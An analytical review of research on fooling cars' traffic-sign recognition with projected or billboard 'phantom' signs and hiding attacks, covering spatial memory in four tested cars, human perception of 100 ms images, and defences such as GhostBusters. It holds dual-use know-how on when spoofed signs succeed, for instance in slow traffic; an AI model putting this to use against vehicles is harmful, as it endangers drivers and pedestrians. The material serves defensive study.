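appearing attack: 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₘ)

Earlier studies usually averaged the success rate over all frames or distances, which can be misleading. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attack that never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second has an average success rate of 50%. On a car with spatial memorization, a hiding attack with this pattern would always fail, because the car stores the real sign in the first half, while an appearing attack would always succeed.

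When the researchers recalculated the results of existing hiding attacks in this way, the success rate for attackers with full knowledge of the model fell from about 56% to about 7%. One design improvement that had seemed to add more than 20 percentage points added only about 1. These calculations are for research models, so they show how much the scoring method matters, but not how often the attacks would work on a production car.

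A faster car has fewer chances to store the sign. If t is 1 second and the car can read signs from 50 m away, an approach contains about 22 stretches at 5 mph but only three full ones at 50 km/h. A false sign with a 10% chance in each stretch would succeed on about 90% of approaches at the lower speed and 27% at the higher. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time in each stretch would succeed on about 10% of approaches at the lower speed and 73% at the higher. The advantage for false signs is therefore largest in slow traffic.

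### Where the simple formulas go wrong

Successive moments on one approach are rarely independent, because the camera, the sign and the light stay much the same.

Suppose a fake has a 60% chance of working at each moment on half of all approaches, perhaps those in good light, and no chance on the rest. Its average p is still 0.3, but over ten moments an appearing attack succeeds on about 50% of approaches instead of 97%. A hiding attack with the same pattern succeeds on about 0.3%, which is still very low but 500 times the earlier figure. In the extreme case, where an attack works either throughout an approach or not at all, both types succeed 30% of the time and memory makes no difference.

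A car may also need to detect a sign in more than one frame before it reacts. *AdROD* (2026) describes a simulated car that begins to stop only after detecting a stop sign in at least three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. If that window were five frames long and each frame had an independent 30% chance of a false detection, the car would accept the sign in about 15% of windows. The rule makes a false sign less likely to be accepted, but over ten separate windows the chance of at least one acceptance would still be about 80%.

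An acceptance can also come too late to make the car brake. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports a simulation with false stop signs. Fakes made with an older method fooled the detector only at short range and never made the simulated car stop in ten runs. Fakes that worked from much farther away made it stop every time. The researchers attribute the difference to how much time the car had to react. One late acceptance may be enough to put a symbol on the dashboard, but the car can brake for a false stop sign only if it accepts the sign early enough.

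### Hiding tests on the same four cars

Wang and colleagues also tested whether existing hiding attacks work on these cars. They used three published methods on real stop signs and 25 mph signs, calculating the pattern for each method with two research models. With five pairings of car and sign, this made 30 combinations. They ran each three times on a rooftop car park in bright afternoon light, starting about 50 m from the sign and driving at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

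In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, both against C2's recognition of stop signs, it worked on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, where the researchers had mostly tested other research models. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs on every run.

An attack that failed three times could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, so some of the 28 attacks might occasionally work. The low speed gave the cars many chances to read the real sign, which makes hiding it harder than in normal traffic. Wang and colleagues also had to rebuild all three methods because the original researchers had not released their code, and the rebuilt versions may have been weaker.

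The researchers suggest that spatial memorization may be a major reason for the low success rate. That is plausible for C3 and C4, but the results across the cars don't support it well. C1, the only car without long-term memory, resisted all six attacks on its stop sign. C2 remembered stop signs for a minute, yet two attacks hid the sign from it for the whole approach. Differences between the cars' detectors must therefore matter a great deal, and the tests can't separate their effect from memory's.

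Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The figure seems too high for a lower limit because it counts all sales of the five candidate brands, including one brand they didn't test and models that may use other systems.

### What follows for false signs

The hiding tests provide little evidence about false signs, so the 6.67% does not show that these cars are hard to fool in general. A detector can be good at finding damaged or altered signs because it accepts a wide range of images, and that tolerance could also make it accept more fakes.

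UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study described attacks that make "nonexistent signs appear out of nowhere", and quoted Wang as calling a fake stop sign "much easier than we expected" to produce. The car tests covered only hiding attacks and the memory of real signs. The claim about fake stop signs is inferred from the discovery of this memory and the calculations based on it. The inference is reasonable because a car that mistakes a fake sign for a real one will probably store it in the same way, but a car could also check a sign again before storing it.

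Later tests on two production cars, by a team that included Wang and a co-author of the memory study, did use false signs, which showed speed limits and a children crossing. Old readings left in memory can't explain the 97% acceptance rate in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, because the researchers moved the car away after each run and made sure its memory was clear. They tested false stop signs only on research models, not on either car. At night, those models accepted the fake 47.8% of the time, and the researchers expect memory to raise this to 100% in a complete system.

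None of these experiments shows whether a car would store a sign shown very briefly. The shortest display in the memory test was 1 second, ten times the 100 ms that the Mobileye 630 PRO accepted. For the three cars that stored signs, the minimum display time could be anything up to 1 second. The Ben-Gurion tests showed signs for less time, but they used different equipment and measured only whether the systems accepted a sign. A car might accept a sign without storing its position.

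Repeating the memory test with the image shown for 100 to 500 ms would answer the question for a given car. For speed limits, the researchers would have to drive past the sign's position every time, because the car's display doesn't change until then, even if the car has already accepted the image. A driver of such a car who missed the image would see a new speed limit appear some time later, with no sign in view.

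No one seems to have independently replicated the memory test, and an exact replication is difficult because the cars are anonymous. Wang and colleagues told the manufacturers about their findings, but none appears to have responded publicly.

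## What a person can see in a tenth of a second

A driver can more easily ignore a false reading if they saw the image that caused it. People describing the Ben-Gurion tests have assumed that drivers usually wouldn't see it. Ars Technica calls 100 ms "brief enough that many humans wouldn't spot the fake sign at all". In the WIRED article that Cyber@BGU reposted, Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, says of the Tesla tests that "the driver won't even notice at all".

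Neither article mentions a test on people. Nassi and colleagues had no human observers in their Mobileye experiments, and they concluded from the 100 ms result only that a spoofed sign does not have to stay up for long. According to the article reposted by Cyber@BGU, the group used an algorithm for the billboard tests to predict which parts of a picture people would find uninteresting, but nobody seems to have checked this by asking drivers what they saw. Mirsky replied to Tesla that people using Autopilot do not give the road their full attention, which is a different claim from saying that the image is too brief to see.

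Whether a driver would "see" a brief sign can mean at least four things:

- detecting it, which means reporting that something appeared
- identifying it, for example as a limit of 90
- noticing it while driving, with no warning that it is coming
- remembering it afterwards

The human detection threshold is only the display time people need to notice an image. When a car accepts a fake sign, the task is closer to identification, because the system has to classify the image as a particular sign. The fairest comparison is therefore with how long people need to identify an image.

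### Bloch's law

In 1885, the French researcher Adolphe-Moïse Bloch asked whether a light could appear so briefly that nobody would see it. Gorea (2015) translates his report in *A Refresher of the Original Bloch's Law Paper (Bloch, July 1885)*. Bloch watched a candle through slots in a spinning box, which let the light through for 1/1119 of a second, or about 0.9 ms. He could still see the candle, but it disappeared when he dimmed it with a sheet of translucent paper. For exposures of up to about 52 ms, he found that a light twice as bright needed half the time to be visible.

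This relationship is now known as Bloch's law. At the point where a person can just detect a flash,

L × t = k, if t is less than t_c

where L is the brightness of the flash (its luminance), t is its duration, k is a constant for the particular image and conditions, and t_c is the critical duration. Beyond the critical duration, extra time helps much less.

Suppose the critical duration is 50 ms and a dim sign shown for 50 ms is just visible at a brightness of 10 units, so k is 500. A 25 ms display would need a brightness of 20, and a 5 ms display would need 100. A 100 ms display would still need nearly 10, rather than the 5 given by the formula, because the formula no longer applies beyond the critical duration.

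People therefore have no single shortest time for detecting an image. Mamassian and Wexler (2026) confirmed the trade-off between duration and contrast with pictures of faces in *The meaningfulness of searching for minimal exposure duration to understand visual perception*. Three people compared a face shown for 2.8 ms at full contrast with one shown for two or three times as long at lower contrast. Bloch's law predicts that the two look equally strong when the longer one has 50% of the contrast at twice the duration, or 33% at three times the duration. The measured averages were 45% and 32%. Below about 30 to 40 ms, the faces all seemed to last equally long, and the shorter ones just looked fainter.

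*Landolt C acuity follows Bloch's Law for short-duration flashes* (Ketz, Bach and Heinrich, 2026) gives a typical critical duration of 30 to 100 ms, which is longer when the eye has adapted to the dark. A sign shown for 100 ms is at the top of that range. In daylight, cutting the display time from 100 to 50 ms might hardly affect whether an attentive person could detect the sign.

### Identifying a brief image

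Ketz and colleagues also tested whether the trade-off applies to recognising a shape. They showed 19 people, aged 20 to 30, a ring with a gap in it and asked which of eight directions the gap faced. This is a fairly good stand-in for reading a digit, because an 8 and a 3 also differ by small gaps. The participants sat 4 m from the screen in a dim room and used one eye. The ring appeared in flashes lasting from 0.125 to 512 ms.

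At the four lower levels of total light, which included flashes of up to 128 ms, the smallest gap that people could identify depended almost entirely on total light, meaning brightness multiplied by time. At the highest level, people could identify smaller gaps in longer, dimmer flashes than in shorter, brighter ones. Based on the reported averages, the gap had to be about 1.6 times as wide in a fairly dim 128 ms flash as with unlimited viewing time. Some of that difference may come from brightness, since the unlimited test was a separate measurement. If the same ratio applied to road signs, a driver who could normally read a sign from 80 m would have to be within about 50 m to read it in 128 ms.

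People can also read words shown for much less time. *Visual word recognition* reports an experiment in which words appeared for only 17 ms and another pattern appeared 400 ms later. Participants made almost no errors when they judged the meaning of one word, and were right nearly 95% of the time when they judged two.

In the best-known study of briefly shown photographs, *Speed of processing in the human visual system* (1996), Thorpe, Fize and Marlot showed people photographs they had never seen before for 20 ms each and asked them to respond only if the picture contained an animal. People were right about 94% of the time, and their earliest responses came less than 300 ms after the picture appeared. Electrical recordings from the scalp began to differ between animal and non-animal pictures after about 150 ms. Fabre-Thorpe's *The characteristics and limits of rapid visual categorization*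 describes this study as the first to estimate the processing time for such a task.

Each picture was on the screen for 20 ms, but the brain took roughly 150 ms to tell the two kinds of picture apart, and most of that time was after the picture had gone. So a person who needs 300 ms to react to a sign does not need to see it for that long.

### Masking by the next image

After a picture disappears, a trace of it stays in the visual system for perhaps 200 to 300 ms, so the brain can keep processing it. Another image shown in the same place can interrupt this processing, an effect called masking. *Exploring website gist through rapid serial visual presentation* cites a finding by Loftus, Shimamura and Johnson that leaving a picture unmasked helps about as much as showing it for an extra 100 ms.

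The difference matters for the car tests. A driver can continue to process a sign projected onto a white screen after it disappears, because only the plain screen remains. A sign inserted into a video advertisement is followed by more of the advertisement, which may act as a mask.

*The time course of visual processing* (Bacon-Macé, Macé and colleagues, 2005) measured how much time people need to process an image before a strong mask appears. Sixteen people saw grey photographs for about 6 ms each, followed by about 100 ms of rapidly changing high-contrast patterns. The task was again to respond when a photograph contained an animal, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

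| Time from start of picture to start of mask | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| 6 ms | 51.9% |
| 44 ms | 85.6% |
| 106 ms | 91.4% |

With the 6 ms delay, people responded about as often as when there was no picture. With a 12 ms delay, they did better than chance. The scores at 44, 81 and 106 ms did not differ significantly, so most of the benefit of extra time came in the first 40 to 60 ms. People would probably have done at least as well with a picture that stayed on the screen for the full 106 ms as they did with this one, which disappeared after 6 ms.

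In *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013) used photographs to mask one another. They showed sequences of six pictures, each shown for 13, 27, 53 or 80 ms, and asked whether the sequence included a picture matching a short name, such as "swan" or "traffic jam". The target was never first or last. Sixteen people read the name before the sequence and another 16 read it afterwards.

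Both groups did better than chance at every duration, including 13 ms. A repeat with new participants and sequences of 12 pictures gave the same overall result. This shows that people sometimes understand a picture shown for 13 ms, but not that they do so reliably. The researchers measured sensitivity with a score called d′, where 0 means guessing. For the group that read the name first, the reported statistics imply a d′ of about 0.7 at 13 ms with six pictures and 0.5 with 12. At those scores, a person with no preference for "yes" or "no" would be right about 64% and 60% of the time.

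Many of the photographs also contain large plain areas, such as sky, that may not interrupt the processing of the previous picture, which would make them less effective as masks. Four later experiments tested this by repeating the six-picture task with different types of mask, using 16 people for each type.

| Masks | 13 ms | 27 ms | 53 ms | 80 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Above chance | Above chance | Above chance | Above chance |
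| Noise resembling natural scenes | Above chance | Above chance | Above chance | Above chance |
| Coloured squares | No clear effect | Above chance | Above chance | Above chance |
| Dense coloured lines | No clear effect | No clear effect | Above chance | Above chance |

With the coloured lines, a statistical comparison favoured the explanation that people were guessing, by about 12 to 1 at 13 ms and 5 to 1 at 27 ms. So the 13 ms result may depend on weak masks. But this dispute concerns displays much shorter than those in the car tests. People identified targets more often than chance at 53 ms with every type of mask, and the Mobileye device needed about twice that time.

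### Where the driver is looking

The people in these experiments knew where to look and roughly when. In the test by Ketz and colleagues, a sound announced each flash 700 ms in advance. A driver has no such warning and may be looking somewhere else.

Human vision is sharpest in an area about 2 degrees across, and central vision as a whole covers about 5 degrees, according to Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021), in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*. If a driver looks straight down the road, a sign 3 m to the side of that line falls outside central vision once the car is within about 69 m. At 30 m, the sign is 5.7 degrees off centre, and a 60 cm sign spans about 1.1 degrees.

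Drivers can still detect objects far from the centre of gaze, but find it harder to identify them, especially among trees, posts and other signs. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that people can identify signs with unusual outlines there, but more easily confuse signs that share an outline and differ only in their symbols or text. For example, a driver might notice a round speed limit sign appear briefly at the roadside without knowing what number it showed.

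If a sign is permanent, the driver can solve this problem by looking at it, but a 100 ms sign hardly ever leaves time for that. In one experiment cited by Potter and colleagues, the fastest eye movements towards a face took about 100 ms, even though people were waiting to make them. At that speed, a driver's eyes would arrive as the sign disappeared. A sign shown for 417 or 500 ms would leave some time to look if it caught the driver's attention quickly.

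The driver could also already be looking in the right place, but glances at any one object are short. People move their eyes three or four times a second, so each fixation, the pause between two movements, lasts roughly 250 to 330 ms. *Billboard in Focus* (Pizarroso, Berger Haladová and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of eight drivers who wore eye-tracking glasses on the same route in Bratislava. The data set sorts 145 billboards into those that drivers did not fixate, those they fixated for up to 250 ms, and those they fixated for longer. The reported accuracy figures imply that drivers fixated 16 of the 29 billboards set aside for testing for up to 250 ms. The paper also cites earlier studies in which glances at advertisements lasted up to a second or longer.

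These times make it possible to estimate how often a brief sign would coincide with a glance. If a billboard is in view for V seconds and the driver looks at it once for g seconds, a sign that appears on it for t seconds at an unrelated moment overlaps the glance with a chance of about

(g + t) / V

For a billboard that is in view for 10 seconds, this gives:

| Length of glance | 100 ms sign | 500 ms sign |
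|---|---|---|
| 250 ms | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| 1 second | 11% | 15% |

The calculation counts even a partial overlap, so the chance of a full view is lower. However, it ignores off-centre vision and the possibility that the sign itself attracts a glance. It also does not apply to a sign straight ahead, like the one in the Mobileye tests, where a driver would normally be looking. Still, a driver with perfect eyesight could easily miss a 100 ms sign on a roadside billboard because they were looking elsewhere. A forward-facing camera records both the road and the roadside in every frame.

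### Attention and inattentional blindness

People can miss an object in plain view, even when looking at it, because their attention is on something else. This is called inattentional blindness, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe several forms of it on the road. Drivers on familiar routes can stop paying attention to signs, and drivers talking to a passenger can miss hazards. Some drivers look towards a motorcycle and still pull out in front of it, a type of accident that researchers call "looked but failed to see".

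A related effect is change blindness, in which people miss an obvious change in a scene. In the usual test, the experimenter briefly shows a scene, then a blank, then the scene again with something added or removed. The blank hides the sudden movement or flicker that would normally draw attention to the change. In experiments that removed such cues, drivers missed changes to traffic signs even when they knew to look for them.

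A sign that flashes up while the driver's eyes are open keeps those cues, so it should be easier to notice. An eye movement or a blink at the right moment could hide them, but blinks alone would not explain many misses. If a driver blinks 15 times a minute and each blink covers the eyes for 0.2 seconds, a blink would completely hide a 0.1-second sign only about 2.5% of the time.

Drivers also pay more attention to things that matter for driving. In one experiment that Kotseruba and Tsotsos review, people missed changes to trees and buildings more often than changes to vehicles and signs. A spoofed sign might therefore attract more attention than an equally brief picture of something else.

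None of this research measured how often drivers notice a sign shown for 100 ms. It gives good reasons to expect that drivers will miss some of these signs, particularly on a busy or familiar road, but it doesn't provide a percentage that could replace "many humans" in the Ars Technica article.

### What drivers remember

Researchers can study attention to real signs by stopping drivers shortly after they pass one and asking what it showed. A correct answer depends on both noticing the sign and remembering it. If 80% of drivers noticed a sign and 60% of those remembered it when asked, 48% would report it correctly. From that figure alone, the researcher could not tell how many of the other drivers had never noticed the sign and how many had forgotten it.

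Potter and colleagues note that people remember pictures poorly when shown them in a rapid sequence at 100 to 200 ms each, even though they can detect a named picture at much shorter durations. In their own six-picture experiment, people chose after each target between two pictures that both fitted the name. Those who had reported seeing the target chose correctly 73% of the time. Those who had missed it scored 52%, about what they would get by guessing.

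Even people who had just detected a picture often could not tell it from a similar one. A driver whose car has braked for no visible reason is also likely to be distracted before anyone asks about signs. The driver's report that there was no sign is therefore weak evidence that the sign was invisible.

### Comparing people with the two systems

The table puts the main results next to the displays that the two driver-assistance systems accepted.

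| Observer | Task | Display and viewing conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Decide whether a photograph contains an animal | 20 ms, no mask, watching a screen | About 94% correct |
| People | Same | 6 ms, strong mask 44 ms after the picture starts | 85.6% correct |
| People | Same | 6 ms, strong mask 106 ms after the picture starts | 91.4% correct |
| People | Detect a named photograph | 13 ms, other photographs before and after | Above chance, roughly 60 to 64% when named in advance |
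| People | Same | 53 ms, dense coloured lines before and after | Above chance |
| People | Find the gap in a small ring | 128 ms, no mask, dim room, warning sound | Gap about 1.6 times as wide as with unlimited time |
| Mobileye 630 PRO | Report a projected sign | 100 ms, car driving towards the screen at about 25 km/h | Accepted, success rate not stated |
| Tesla Model X | Report a projected stop sign | 417 ms, screen 2 m ahead | Accepted every time |

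Attentive people can identify a lot in 100 ms, and they need far less time in the easier conditions. The Mobileye device is not known to accept signs shown for less than 100 ms, so there is no evidence that it reads signs faster than a person looking straight at them.

Several differences between the laboratory and the road weaken the comparison. The photographs in Potter and colleagues' experiments were 10.3 degrees wide, as wide as a 60 cm sign looks from about 3.3 m. The participants were 18 to 35 years old, while many drivers are older and take in less from a single glance. A spoofed sign may also be faint, especially if it is projected in daylight. The ring test partly addresses the difference in size because it measured the smallest detail people could identify, but it also used high contrast and young participants.

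100 ms therefore seems more than enough time for a person to read a bright sign that is large enough and close to the centre of gaze. If a driver missed such a sign, the most likely reasons would be attention and the direction of gaze. Masking is a less likely explanation at this duration, because even a strong mask did little harm after 40 to 60 ms, although it may matter more for small digits or off-centre signs. For a faint or distant sign, eyesight could be the limit.

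A direct comparison would need drivers and cameras to view the same image from the same distance in the same light. Researchers would have to vary the display time and record the success rates for detection and identification at each duration. They would also have to show the same background after the sign disappears, since a blank screen and a moving advertisement mask the sign differently. Eye tracking would separate drivers who looked elsewhere from those who looked at the sign but missed it.

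Two groups of drivers would be useful. One would know that a sign was going to flash and would show what people can see. The other would drive normally, and the researchers would ask them about the sign straight afterwards. The second group is much harder to test, because after the first question a driver knows what to expect. Each person therefore provides only one unexpected trial, whereas a camera can repeat the same test hundreds of times. If half of 100 drivers noticed the sign, the result would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

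## Depth, surface, light and place: the cues that could expose a fake

A driver who sees a speed limit glowing on a hedge can dismiss it at once, even if its outline, colours and number are correct. It has no plate or post, leaves show through the digits, it may be brighter than anything else in view, and a hedge is not a normal place for a sign. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi and colleagues projected signs onto the leaves of a tree and drove towards it at about 25 km/h, and the Mobileye 630 PRO reported them as real. The device evidently doesn't need a smooth surface, a sensible location or the other cues a driver would use, although the researchers don't state the number of drives.

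### A projected pedestrian

A car with sensors besides its camera could detect that a projection has no depth. The Tesla Model X in the Ben-Gurion tests had a forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors. Tesla's press material lists 12 ultrasonic sensors, according to *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, an Ars Technica article reposted by Cyber@BGU.

The researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove the Tesla towards it with cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The car treated the picture as a person and braked to 14 mph (23 km/h). The researchers don't report how often they repeated this, or why the car slowed by only 4 mph.

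On their project page, Nassi and colleagues say they believe the car probably follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, braking for anything that looks like a person even if the other sensors detect nothing. In *Demo*, they state more firmly that the car resolves the disagreement between its camera and its depth sensors by treating the phantom as real.

Watching a car brake for a fake can't show whether its other sensors could have exposed it, because the software may never have compared them. Ultrasonic sensors are mainly for parking and reach only a few metres, which a car covers in less than a second at 18 mph. Radar detects metal much better than it detects people, and many systems ignore stationary objects because they would otherwise brake constantly for bridges and signposts. A missing radar echo is therefore weak evidence that nobody is there.

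The television demonstration in *Demo* is an even poorer example of such a disagreement, because the television was a solid object that the depth sensors could detect, and only the stop sign on it was fake.

Braking may also be the right policy for pedestrians. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the chance that the person is real exceeds about 1 in 1,000, and a picture could easily reach that threshold. The article that Cyber@BGU reposted makes a similar argument and describes most of the Tesla's responses as fairly reasonable. But if missing a real speed limit is about as bad as displaying a false one, the car can be much stricter with speed limit signs and should report one only when it is more likely real than fake.

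### How GhostBusters examines a sign

The Ben-Gurion group proposed looking for the missing cues in the camera image itself. Its system, GhostBusters, checks a sign after the ordinary detector finds it. The group described the design in *Protecting Autonomous Cars from Phantom Attacks* (2023), an article in Communications of the ACM, and in a patent application, *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023).

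By comparing hundreds of phantoms with real objects, the researchers found seven properties that can give a phantom away: size, viewing angle, focus, context, surface, light and depth. A sign projected at a slant, for example, may look skewed in a way that doesn't match its position in the picture, and parts of it may be blurry because a projector is in focus only over a limited range of distances. GhostBusters uses the last four properties, each with its own small neural network:

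1. The context network receives the area around the sign, with the sign itself blanked out, and estimates whether a sign belongs there. In the patent application's example, the software cuts out a ninth of the frame, shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels and blanks the middle 45 by 45.
2. The surface network receives a close-up of the sign in full colour and looks for patterns that a real sign wouldn't have, such as bricks or leaves.
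3. The light network receives the same close-up with each pixel reduced to the highest of its red, green and blue values. Pure red and pure white both come out at the maximum, so a red ring largely disappears and the brightness of the sign stands out.
4. The depth network receives the optical flow, which is a map of how far and in which direction each part of the picture has moved since the previous frame.
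5. A fifth network combines the results and decides whether the sign is real. It receives values from an inner layer of each of the other four, which contain more detail than a final yes or no.

The depth network works because nearby objects move across the image faster than distant ones as the car drives forward. If a stationary point is Z metres ahead and appears x pixels from the point the car is heading towards, then after the car has travelled s metres it shifts outwards by

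x s / (Z − s)

Suppose a real sign is 20 m ahead, 200 pixels from that point, with a wall 20 m behind it. The car travels 0.23 m between two frames, so the sign shifts by 2.3 pixels and the part of the wall next to it shifts by 1.2. The movement changes sharply at the sign's edge. If the sign is projected on a wall 20 m ahead, the sign and the wall around it both shift by 2.3 pixels, so there is no such change.

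This cue weakens with distance and disappears when the car is stationary. At four times the distances, the two shifts differ by only 0.3 pixels, which is hard to measure. A real sign is also flat, so the network has to rely on the gap between the sign and its background. A genuine speed-limit sign mounted directly on a tunnel wall or a bridge has no gap and looks like a projection. At night, the background may be too dark for the software to measure its movement.

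The researchers chose several networks because they expected a single one to rely mostly on brightness, the most obvious difference, and to miss phantoms that were no brighter than a real sign.

### What the test measured

The researchers recorded real signs with a dashboard camera while driving around a city at night. They then recorded phantoms in an area where they had projected 40 types of sign onto nine surfaces. They trained the system on 20,432 images and tested it on another 5,108. For the context network, they used a separate set of 20,658 road images, some with a sign in the blanked area and some without.

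GhostBusters detected 99.4% of the phantoms and did not reject any real signs. However, according to the patent application, the researchers chose a threshold that gave no false alarms on the test set, so that choice guaranteed the second result. Even if they had fixed the threshold in advance, the test could not have proved that the false-alarm rate was zero. If half of the images showed real signs and each was independent of the rest, a test with no false alarms would support a rate below about 0.12%. At 0.12%, a car that passes 100 signs a day would reject a real one about every eight days.

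The patent application also gives the detection rate for different combinations of networks, each with its threshold set to give no false alarms:

| Networks used | Phantoms detected |
|---|---|
| Context | 4.9% |
| Depth | 15.0% |
| Surface | 79.6% |
| Surface and light | 0% |
| Context, surface and light | 66.7% |
| Context and surface | 98.6% |
| Light and depth | 98.5% |
| Surface and depth | 99.0% |
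| Surface, light and depth | 99.3% |
| All four | 99.4% |
| One ordinary network | 90.6% |

Some of these figures look strange. For example, adding the light network to the surface network reduces detection from 79.6% to zero. This is probably because the threshold is so strict that a single real sign with a very suspicious score pushes it high enough for every phantom to pass. The measure therefore depends heavily on a few unusual images, and small differences between the combinations mean little.

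The researchers conclude that each of the four networks contributes, but the table only partly supports this. Depth is clearly useful, since every combination that includes it and at least one of surface and light detects 98.5% or more. But leaving out context lowers the detection rate by only 0.1 percentage points, which is two or three images if half of the test set were phantoms.

The patent application gives the single network's detection rate as 90.6%, but the 2023 article gives 97.6%, also with no false alarms. The two figures differ in one digit, so one of them may be a misprint. The single network missed nearly 16 times as many phantoms as the committee if the first figure is right, and four times as many if the second is.

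The article is also inconsistent about how many attacks would still succeed. On their own, the seven sign detectors tested accepted between 81.2% and 99.7% of the phantoms. The introduction gives the success rate after adding GhostBusters as 0.01%, while the results section gives an average below 1%. The second figure fits the rest of the data: if GhostBusters misses 0.6% of the phantoms the detectors accept, about 0.5% to 0.6% of all phantoms get through. A rate of 0.01% is too small for the test to measure, since one success among all 5,108 images would be 0.02%. It may be the fraction 0.01, or 1%, with a percent sign added by mistake. The researchers also report results at a second, more lenient threshold, which could account for some of the difference.

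Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. GhostBusters took an average of 1.2 ms per sign on a desktop graphics card. The researchers processed signs in batches of 500, which uses such a card efficiently, so a single sign in a car might take longer. But at 30 frames a second there are 33 ms between frames, so checking a sign could take many times longer and still finish before the next frame.

### Night streets and nine surfaces

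The 99.4% applies to projections at night. In the dark, a projected sign tends to be brighter than a real one, and the light network can learn to use this difference. In daylight a projection is paler, so the difference may disappear or reverse, and the training images include no daylight projections. Nassi and colleagues found in their ambient-light test that the 630 PRO accepted some projected signs in daylight, so a car would need protection then too.

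They also include no screens, although the Tesla stopped for a stop sign on a television. A screen is smooth, so the surface network would find no bricks or leaves. It gives off its own light, but so does a genuine electronic speed-limit sign. The context and depth networks might still reject a sign in the corner of an advertisement, but the test provides no evidence of this.

The test images also closely resembled the training images, because both came from the same recordings and neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical. The researchers reduced this problem by including some projections on surfaces that were not in the training set, but there were only nine surfaces in total, so few can have been new. They also recorded the real and projected signs on separate drives, so a network could have scored well by recognising the street lighting or the camera's exposure on each drive,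 without learning much about phantoms. A fairer test would use new streets, with real and projected signs on each one.

The researchers recommend that others collect data with a projector on the roof of the car, which is convenient but changes the depth cue. As the car approaches a wall, a sign projected from the car stays about the same size in the camera's view while the wall grows, whereas a sign projected from the roadside grows along with the wall. A depth network trained on signs projected from the car might not recognise signs projected from the roadside.

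Optical flow measures movement between two frames. When a sign has only just appeared, it isn't in the previous frame, so the software has no real movement to measure and may produce a meaningless pattern. The depth network could learn to treat such patterns as suspicious, but only from examples, and the researchers don't describe any flashing signs in the training data. Even a sign shown for only 100 ms usually appears in about three frames, so the system would normally get at least one usable pair.

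The researchers tested deliberate attempts to evade GhostBusters, using eight published methods that alter an image to mislead a network, with full knowledge of the system. On average, the committee's accuracy was more than 50% higher than that of any of its members. A real attacker would have less control than in this test, because a projector can't remove the wall's texture or create a gap behind the sign.

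### Later detectors

*PhaDe* and *DeGhost*, both from 2024, address the same problem. *PhaDe* detects phantom spoofing attacks on autonomous vehicles, while *DeGhost* covers autonomous recognition systems more generally. The papers describing them both cite the 2020 conference paper by Nassi and colleagues. A high detection rate from either system would be stronger evidence than GhostBusters' 99.4% if the test included daylight, screens and unfamiliar streets.

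*VOGUES*, by Muller, Man and colleagues, checks whether an object has the right parts. It uses pose estimation to locate parts such as a person's head and limbs, then compares them with the output of the detector and the tracking software. This should expose an object without arms or legs that the detector has labelled a person. The method seems less suited to phantoms, because a good picture of a pedestrian has all the right parts. A traffic sign has few parts to check, and a spoofed one usually has them too.

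### Signs in advertisements and on vehicles

A camera can also report a false sign when the image is real, permanent and printed but means something else. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi and colleagues followed a car with a lottery advertisement on its back around a closed car park, and the 630 PRO reported one of the lottery numbers as a 30 km/h limit and another as a 50 km/h limit.

The researchers had changed the first number from 35 to 30 because the device doesn't recognise limits of 35. The 50 was already in the original advertisement. That result is the more worrying of the two because it suggests that an ordinary advertisement could cause the same error without an attacker.

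The paper describes the attack as undetectable to drivers, but the researchers did not test this on anyone. Drivers can see the number and know from context, which the device does not use, that it is a lottery number. The paper also concludes that such advertisements can make cars slow down or speed up, but the experiment showed only a false number on the device's display.

Research detectors make similar mistakes with pictures of people. *bAdvertisement* shows one identifying a person in a bus advertisement as a pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues note that this often doesn't matter, because the car has to avoid the bus anyway. A speed limit on a bus is different, because the correct response to the bus doesn't involve changing the limit. The paper also mentions a Tesla that tried to slow down because it mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

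Ignoring every sign on a vehicle would prevent the lottery error. It would also stop the car from obeying the round plates on the backs of many lorries and trailers, which show those vehicles' own speed limits. A camera system could recognise signs on vehicles fairly easily, because their images barely grow while the car follows. But roadworks vehicles sometimes carry genuine signs that apply to everyone behind them. The system would have to tell these vehicles from ordinary lorries, and if it mistook one for a lorry, it would miss a real limit.

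In principle, a map could mark billboards as areas where the camera should not report signs, because they stay in one place for years. This wouldn't work for advertisements on buses and vans, which can be anywhere.

### Maps, signed codes and depth sensors

The other proposed defences compare the sign with information from outside the camera image. Each catches some fakes that the others miss.

| Check | Fakes it should catch | Fakes it may miss | Genuine signs it may reject |
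|---|---|---|---|
| Map | A limit that makes no sense for the road | A plausible temporary limit | New and temporary signs |
| Signed code on the sign | Any sign without a valid code | A copied code, if the car's position is also wrong | All signs without a code, and any code too small to read |
| Reports from other cars | A sign that only one car has seen | A sign that fooled the other cars too | A sign put up minutes ago |
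| Depth sensor | A projection on a wall or a tree | A solid counterfeit sign | Signs mounted flat on a wall |

GPS, the extra input that Mobileye's executives mentioned to Ars Technica, gives only the car's position, so the system also needs a map with the speed limit for that road. Such a map would have flagged the 90 km/h sign that the Ben-Gurion drone projected on a street with a 30 km/h limit. It would help much less with a fake 30 km/h sign on a 50 km/h road, which would look like a temporary limit for roadworks. Stop signs are mostly permanent, so a missing entry in an up-to-date map is stronger evidence against a stop sign than against a speed limit sign. A car could require a longer look at an unlisted sign instead of rejecting it.

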